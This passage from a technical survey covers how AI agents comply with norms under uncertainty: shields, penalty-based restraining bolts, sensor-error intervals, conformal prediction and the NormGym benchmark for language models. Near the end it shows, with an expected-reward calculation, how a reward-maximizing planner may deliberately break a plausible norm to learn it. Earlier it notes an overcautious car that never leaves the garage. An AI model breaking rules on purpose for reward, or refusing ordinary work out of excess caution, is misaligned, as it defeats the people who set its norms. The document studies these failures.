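The shield starts without the transition probabilities and estimates them while the agent trains. By default, it assumes the worst case within each range of estimates, so at first it treats almost every action as unsafe and relies mainly on the fallback. In four of the five test environments, it rarely needed the fallback after one or two updates.

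The exception was an aircraft task, where the agent must avoid a plane that changes altitude at random. The shield continued to rely on the fallback, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a mediocre route found early can look safer than routes the agent has hardly explored, so the shield keeps the agent on it. In two other tasks, the shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 40% to 0% and from 99% to about 4%.

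The fallback has no upper limit on risk, so if the safest action has a 40% risk of violating a norm, the shield allows it. The fallback also treats all violations alike. If the model has a permanent "violated" state, every action taken there has a safety probability of zero, so the shield allows them all and no longer enforces contrary-to-duty norms, which specify what the agent must do after breaking another norm.

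### Learning under penalties that follow a ranking

A restraining bolt gives a learning agent extra reward for satisfying formulas in temporal logic. AIhub describes a problem with rewarding norm compliance this way. If cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing, a car satisfies the rule whenever no pedestrians are there, so it might delay reaching its destination to collect more rewards. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalizes violations instead. A contrary-to-duty norm, which applies once another norm has been broken, has its own formula and penalty, so an agent that has broken the first norm still has a reason to obey the second.

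The designer had to find suitable penalties by trial and error, which is difficult when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) showed how to calculate them from a ranking of the norms. The algorithm finds the policies that are best under some set of penalties, along with each policy's expected violations of each norm. Among these, it selects the policy that breaks the top-ranked norm least, using the lower-ranked norms to settle ties. A linear program then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties respects the ranking.

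In a game used to test the method, a merchant gathers resources to sell at a market. The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but the only route passes through one. Given only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. Given both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided a second, although going through the second would have brought more resources.

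The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. Avoiding dangerous areas was the less important norm, but it probably needed the larger penalty because breaking it earned the merchant more, while reaching the market brought a reward anyway. A penalty calculated this way therefore doesn't measure how important a norm is. Calculating the penalties for these two norms took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

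A strict ranking can also make an agent too cautious. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip has some risk of a collision, so the car never leaves the garage. They instead score each policy by how well it follows each norm, with ten times as much weight for each step up in priority, and add the agent's ordinary performance to the score. They then search for penalties that produce a high-scoring policy. A large improvement on a minor norm can then justify a slight loss on a major one.

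The test used Pac-Man with two conflicting norms. The more important one required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, and the other forbade eating ghosts at all. One version added a contrary-to-duty norm, which required Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. The table shows average violations per game for agents trained with PPO.

| Norms used in training | Failed to eat a ghost in time | Ate a ghost | Failed to stop afterwards | Games won |
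|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| the two conflicting norms | 0.04 | 1.03 | – | 82% |
| all three norms | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

Pac-Man must eat one ghost to obey the more important norm, so 1.03 is close to the best it could do. The learning algorithm mattered a lot. Agents trained with DQN on the two conflicting norms won only 18% of games and failed to eat a ghost in time in 41%. Training on the conflicting norms failed altogether when the agents learned from images of the game.

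### Information required and hidden states

The methods differ in what the designer has to provide. Only the severity ranking was built for agents that can't observe the full state.

| Method | What the designer provides | Handles hidden states? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity ranking (Gasparini and colleagues) | full model including sensors, norms, order of severity | yes, for a team |
| Violation costs (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | full model, norms as formulas, a weight for each norm | no |
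| Adaptive shield (Brorholt and colleagues) | possible transitions, safe states, risk limit, fallback margin | no |
| Calculated penalties (the 2025 restraining bolt) | model for the calculation, norms as formulas, complete ranking, relevant facts at each step | no |
| Penalties found by search (the 2026 restraining bolt) | training environment, norms as formulas, scoring rule, relevant facts at each step | no |

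Violation costs are the easiest of the other methods to extend to hidden states, because a planner can average them over a joint belief like any other penalty. Calculated penalties are harder to extend. Some finite penalty is large enough to enforce the ranking when there are finitely many observed states, but there may be no such penalty when states are hidden, since the two-room agent can always listen until opening a door is worth the risk.

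## What if the sensor model or the list of norms is wrong?

A guarantee that an agent will comply with its norms is only as reliable as the agent's belief, sensor model and list of norms. The belief can be wrong even when the model is right, because planners for large problems estimate the belief from samples.

### Samples that miss a rare state

POMCP represents a belief by *K* sampled states, which it updates after each real action and observation (Silver and Veness, 2010, *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*). It picks an old sample at random, simulates the action from that state, and keeps the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one, repeating this until it has *K* new samples. The result approaches the true belief as *K* grows without limit, but a finite set can miss a state entirely. If the samples are independent, they all miss a state of probability *p*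 with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. With 1,000 samples, the chance of missing a state of probability 0.001 is about 37%.

A shield that relies on samples weakens a strict prohibition. A ban on opening any room that might be occupied should keep the agent in the two-room example from ever opening either room, but the shield will let it open the right-hand room as soon as no sample has an occupant there.

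| Lead in reports of "left" | True risk of opening the right room | Chance that 1,000 samples miss the risk | Chance that 10,000 samples miss the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 38% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 0.017% | 84% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 97% | 74% |

The prohibition now acts as a probability limit that the designer never chose. With ten times as many samples, the agent listens only once or twice more.

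A state that disappears from the samples may also never return. Once every sample has the occupant on the left, simulated listening can't produce one with the occupant on the right, because listening doesn't move the occupant. Even ten real reports of "right" in a row would leave the agent just as certain that the occupant is on the left, because 15% of simulated reports are wrong and the algorithm keeps simulating until enough of them match the real one. Silver and Veness call this problem particle deprivation and suggest adding random changes to the samples. This helps enforce a norm only if the changes can alter the fact the norm depends on, which here is the occupant's room.

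Sheng and colleagues say that a large enough set of samples makes their shielded planner safe, but they don't say how large. A planner needs about 4,600 independent samples to have only a 1% chance of missing a state of probability 0.001. It needs far more to measure a small risk accurately. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative error of such an estimate as about 1/√(*Kp*), where *K* is the number of samples and *p* is the risk. For a risk of 0.001, 1,000 samples give an error as large as the risk, and an error of 10% requires 100,000 samples. The paper reduces this error with importance sampling, which draws the rare event more often and gives each of those draws less weight. For example, the planner could put the occupant on the right in half of its samples and weight each of those by 0.002.

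### A sensor that is worse than the model

Exactly computed beliefs are also wrong if the agent assumes the wrong error rates for its sensor. Suppose the two-room agent assumes its sensor's reports are right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. At a lead of two, it calculates a risk of 3.0% and opens the door under a 5% limit, although the true risk is 10%.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies how far a sensor model can deviate before a given policy falls below a required level of performance. If the two-room agent waits for a lead of three, the accuracy of its reports can fall to 73% before the risk of an opening exceeds 5%. With a lead of two, accuracy can fall only to 81%.

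A designer can also allow for wrong probabilities in advance. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) gives each transition probability a range and looks for a finite-state policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, leave the policy unchanged and use probability ranges in a shield.

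### A shield that allows for sensor errors

Scarbro and Mangal consider agents whose sensor includes a neural network, such as an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line while taxiing. The network assigns each image one of a finite set of labels, and *Z(o | s)* is the probability of label *o* in state *s*. The designer knows the effects of actions exactly but has to estimate *Z* from labelled images.

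The method starts with a shield for an agent that can observe its true state. This shield gives a set *Ω(s)* of allowed actions for each state *s*, which are those that keep the agent inside a safe set with probability at least *γ*. The score of an action is the probability that it is allowed in the true state:

$$\varphi_a(b)=\sum_{s\,:\,a\in\Omega(s)} b(s)$$

An action passes if its score is at least a threshold *β*. After two reports of "left", for example, opening the right room scores 0.970, so it passes a threshold of 0.95.

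This score doesn't rule out dead ends. In the hall with the window, entering the corridor scores 1 even if the agent has no idea where the occupant is, because an agent that could see the occupant could always enter safely.

To allow for errors in *Z*, Scarbro and Mangal replace each probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from the number of test images in state *s* and the number of those that received label *o*. If the two-room sensor was right in 85 of 100 test readings for each room, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 76% to 91%. With the accuracy at the lower end, the risk at a lead of two is nearly 9%, so the agent may not open the door under a 5% limit. With 850 correct readings out of 1,000, the lower end is 83% and the risk is about 4%, so the agent may open it.

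All the intervals have to be right at once. The probability that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. With 16 states and 16 labels, the designer can therefore be 95% sure of all 256 intervals if each has a failure probability of at most about 0.0002. Requiring such a low failure probability makes the intervals wider and the shield more cautious.

The intervals remain valid even if the agent visits some states more often than they appear in the test data, because each interval describes the sensor in one particular state. They are less useful if the sensor becomes more or less accurate in those states. For example, if the test images were all taken in clear weather, fog could push the error rates outside every interval.

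### Bounding the belief with linear programs

When each error rate is given as a range, the same history is consistent with many beliefs. The shield allows an action only if its score is at least *β* for every such belief. Tracking the exact set of beliefs would be impractical because the number of its extreme points can grow exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal instead keep a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, and these bounds form an envelope around the set.

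After each action and observation, they update the bounds in three stages:

1. Predict the effect of the action. The predicted probability *y* of each state is a linear function of the old belief.
2. Multiply *y* by the probability *w* of the label that arrived, to get an unnormalized probability *u* = *yw*. Since *y* and *w* are both unknown, this equation isn't linear, so they replace it with four linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies.
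3. Divide by the sum of all the *u* values, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A change of variables, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, turns this fraction into a linear expression.

If *y* lies between *L* and *U*, and *w* lies between *w*⁻ and *w*⁺, the inequalities in the second stage are

$$\begin{aligned}
u &\ge w^-y+Lw-Lw^-, &\quad u &\ge w^+y+Uw-Uw^+,\\
u &\le w^-y+Uw-Uw^-, &\quad u &\le w^+y+Lw-Lw^+
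\end{aligned}$$

For each state, one linear program then finds the lowest possible new probability and another finds the highest. For each action, a final linear program finds the action's lowest score within the envelope. Because the envelope contains every belief consistent with the history, the approximation can block an acceptable action but can't allow one that fails the test.

The worked example has two states and an action that changes neither. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent receives the first of two labels.

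| State | Interval for the first label | Interval for the second label | First label, after using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

The last column is narrower because the probabilities of the two labels must add up to 1. State 1 is least likely if its old probability was 0.4, the label had a probability of 0.7 in state 1, and the label had a probability of 0.4 in state 2. The opposite extremes give the upper bound:

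$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx0.538,\qquad
\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2}\approx0.871$$

If an action is allowed only in state 1, its worst-case score is 0.538, so a shield with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate a probability of 0.727 and allow the action.

### What the shield guarantees

Suppose the intervals contain all the true error rates, which has probability at least *λ* over the choice of test data. Scarbro and Mangal prove that each action the shield allows is then in *Ω(s)* for the true state with probability at least *β*. If the agent starts in the safe set and takes only allowed actions, it stays there for *H* steps with probability at least

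$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

This bound falls quickly as runs get longer. In the aircraft task, *γ* is 1 and a run lasts 20 steps, so a threshold of 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance of avoiding failure. The aircraft actually avoided failure in 66% to 73% of runs. A guarantee of 95% would require a threshold of about 0.997.

### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on the aircraft task (TaxiNet), a cart that has to balance a pole (CartPole), a grid with obstacles, and a grid where the agent has to refuel. The controller was a neural network trained without a shield. When the shield blocked the controller's choice, the agent took a random allowed action. If no action was allowed, the run counted as stuck.

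They compared five shields. The first used only the latest label, the second tracked a single belief with estimated error rates, the third tracked 500 sampled beliefs, and the fourth was the envelope. The fifth was Carr and colleagues' shield, which considers only the belief support. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck. Each adjustable shield is shown at the threshold that gave the fewest failures. Each result comes from 200 runs, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

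| Shield | TaxiNet (16 states, 16 labels) | Obstacle (50 states, 3 labels) | CartPole (82 states, 82 labels) | Refuel (344 states, 29 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest label only | 8.5 failed, 91.5 stuck | 1 failed, 99 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 97.5 stuck |
| Single belief | 35.5 failed, 15.5 stuck | 16 failed, 52.5 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 84 stuck |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 failed, 26.5 stuck | 8.5 failed, 86 stuck | 0.5 failed, 0 stuck | 0 failed, 100 stuck |
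| Envelope | 25.5 failed, 21.5 stuck | 5.5 failed, 80.5 stuck | too slow | too slow |
| Belief support | 9 failed, 91 stuck | 1 failed, 99 stuck | 1.5 failed, 0 stuck | too many supports |

The support-based shield was far too cautious on the first two tasks. Because it does not use probabilities, it found no winning supports in TaxiNet, where every support contained states that required conflicting actions. In CartPole, the labels nearly identify the state, so even the simplest shield worked well.

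The envelope's advantage over a single belief is less clear than it appears in the table. In Obstacle, it reduced failures from 16% to 5.5%, but completed runs fell from 31.5% to 14%. In TaxiNet, lowering the single belief's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 left failures almost unchanged at 36% but raised completed runs to 63%, compared with 53% for the envelope. Scarbro and Mangal also varied the width of the intervals in TaxiNet, using the error rates that an optimizer had found to cause the most failures. With each method at its best setting, the envelope had 27% failures and 19.5% stuck runs, while the single belief had 29.5% failures and 0.5% stuck runs.

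Computing time is the other obstacle. In TaxiNet, each decision took 0.009 milliseconds with a single belief, 21 with sampled beliefs and 83 with the envelope. In Refuel, the sampled beliefs took 384 milliseconds and the envelope was infeasible. Sampled beliefs are faster to compute but, like POMCP's sampled states, may miss the worst case, so they provide no guarantee.

Scarbro and Mangal also tried a shield from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). Its network returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in every state of the set. On a version of TaxiNet with simulated images, at a confidence level of 99.5%, it failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The shield uses only the latest image, so it can't rule out positions that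 earlier images had made unlikely.

### Keeping clear of moving people

A robot in a crowd has no reliable model of where people will walk. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, train a neural network to predict pedestrians' paths up to three steps ahead, then measure how wrong its recent predictions were.

Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, here 95%. The robot keeps the last 30 prediction errors in order of size and takes one of the largest as the region's radius. In their example, the radius is 0.736 grid cells for the next step and 1.329 for the step after. The adaptive version adjusts a number *λ*, which determines the error to use:

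$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\alpha\,(0.05-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here *miss* is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the last region and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how quickly *λ* adjusts. A miss lowers *λ*, which eventually enlarges the region, while a long run without misses shrinks the region.

The robot treats every cell in the region, or in a small safety buffer around it, as forbidden. It then works backwards from the third step to find the winning region, which is the set of belief supports from which it can avoid forbidden cells. It repeats this calculation at every step, and POMCP discards any simulated action that leads outside the winning region.

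Tests of the method consisted of 100 runs in each setting. The pedestrians followed recorded paths of real people, so they could not react to the robot. The table shows the share of time the robot kept its distance in the most crowded version of each scene.

| Scene | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield without error regions | Shield with error regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
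| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

The shield with error regions met the 95% target in every scene. In the GC scene, the trip took 74 seconds instead of 40.

The guarantee covers the average over time, so it allows the robot to be too close 5% of the time. In the GC scene, the robot's closest approach in a run averaged 0.25 cells, half the required buffer. The shield also checks sampled states rather than the exact support, so it can miss a rare position of the robot itself. And the calculation assumes the robot starts each step with a safe way forward, which it may not have if people surround it.

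### Inferring norms from what others do

An agent may also be unsure which norms apply. A designer can treat the norms as hidden, like the state and the monitor, and the agent can update its beliefs about them by watching others. For example, if people regularly pass up something they would enjoy, a norm may be the reason.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.05 to a norm against taking apples from other people's land. It expects 90% of passers-by to leave an apple alone if the norm exists and 10% if it doesn't. Each person who leaves the apple alone multiplies the odds on the norm by nine. The probability rises to 0.32 after one person, 0.81 after two and 0.97 after three.

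In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) build agents that learn in this way. The agents act in a simulated world with apple trees, private territories and a river that needs regular cleaning. There are 68 candidate norms. A prohibition specifies a set of actions and a forbidden result, and an obligation specifies a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

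To judge a norm, the learner predicts how others would plan if they were following it, then compares the prediction with their actual choices. It assumes that everyone else knows the norms and is exponentially more likely to choose better actions. Considering every combination of 68 norms would be impossible, so the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one.

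In principle, the learner could subtract an expected penalty from its reward:

$$R-\sum_{\nu}\Pr(\nu\mid h)\,C(\nu)\,[\text{the agent breaks }\nu]$$

Here *C(ν)* is the cost of breaking norm *ν*, *h* is the history, and the bracket is 1 if the agent breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two simpler rules. With *thresholding*, the agent follows every norm whose probability is above a fixed level. With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows that set for 10 steps, and draws again.

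A fixed threshold ignores how serious a norm is. At a threshold of 0.95, the agent disregards a norm that it is 90% sure of, even if breaking it could kill somebody. If the agent weighed the expected penalty instead, with a reward of 10 for the action and a penalty of 100 for breaking the norm, it would refrain at any probability above 0.1.

In one experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real. This means it had learned roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When only one norm was in force, just 6% of the norms it learned were real.

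The learner inferred some false norms from regularities that had another cause. For example, the river never became very dirty because the cleaners did their work, but the learner concluded that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted. It inferred other false norms because it treated each norm separately, so one piece of evidence counted in favour of several overlapping rules. False norms are a problem for a shield because each one removes actions and makes it more likely that none remain.

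The learner also missed a real norm, which required farmers to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time, and the learner's confidence in the norm reached only 0.4.

When new agents gradually replaced old ones, prohibitions passed from one generation to the next even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the agents collectively forgot their obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that sampling contributed, because an agent gave up on an obligation whenever the next draw left it out. An agent that is 90% sure of an obligation has only a 73% chance of drawing it three times in a row, as a 30-step task would require.

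These agents could see the whole state and one another's actions. With noisy sensors, the learner would also have to consider that an agent might have broken a norm by mistake.

### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm from the people around them. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where 5 to 9 scripted agents follow a hidden norm. The newcomer sees everyone's position and actions, and a red cross marks anyone who has just broken the norm. The paper describes this as a decision process in which only the norm is hidden.

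The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that models can't rely on customs they already know. They fall into four groups:

- access, such as leaving only by the left door;
- procedure, such as never moving on two turns in a row;
- coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag;
- allocation, such as choosing a seat according to the colour of one's shirt.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and write down what it believes. It must then complete new tasks using that belief, without further feedback. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the task and never breaks the norm. The table gives success rates in percent for the layout where the newcomer learned.

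| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| People (best result for each norm) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks themselves, so its main difficulty was following the norm. Its success rate fell only to 51.3% in layouts it had not seen before. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and use the best performer on each, so they show that the tasks are possible but not how well a typical person does.

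The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. It then saw others make 173 such moves without a sanction, but kept the belief until it was sanctioned itself. Since this world marks every violation immediately, a Bayesian learner would have rejected the belief after the first of those moves.

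An agent that learns norms from its own violations has to break a norm to learn it, and a planner that maximizes reward may do so deliberately. Suppose an agent has 20 chances to take a shortcut worth 1 each time, there is a 0.5 probability that a norm forbids the shortcut, and the sanction for breaking the norm is −5. If the agent tries the shortcut once and stops if it is sanctioned, its expected reward is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 8, compared with 0 if it never tries. A designer who doesn't want such experiments has to forbid actions that might break a plausible norm, or give the agent another way to learn the norms, such as asking.

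Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether others' actions were permitted. Its success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Real communities are harder in some ways, because sanctions may be delayed, private or mistaken, and norms can change. But NormGym does separate learning a norm from following it. With the norm available, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 99.7% of its tasks, so nearly all of its remaining failures were violations that a shield with the same norm could have blocked. A shield could have closed the larger gap, between 44.0% and 90.7%, only if somebody had first given it the norm.
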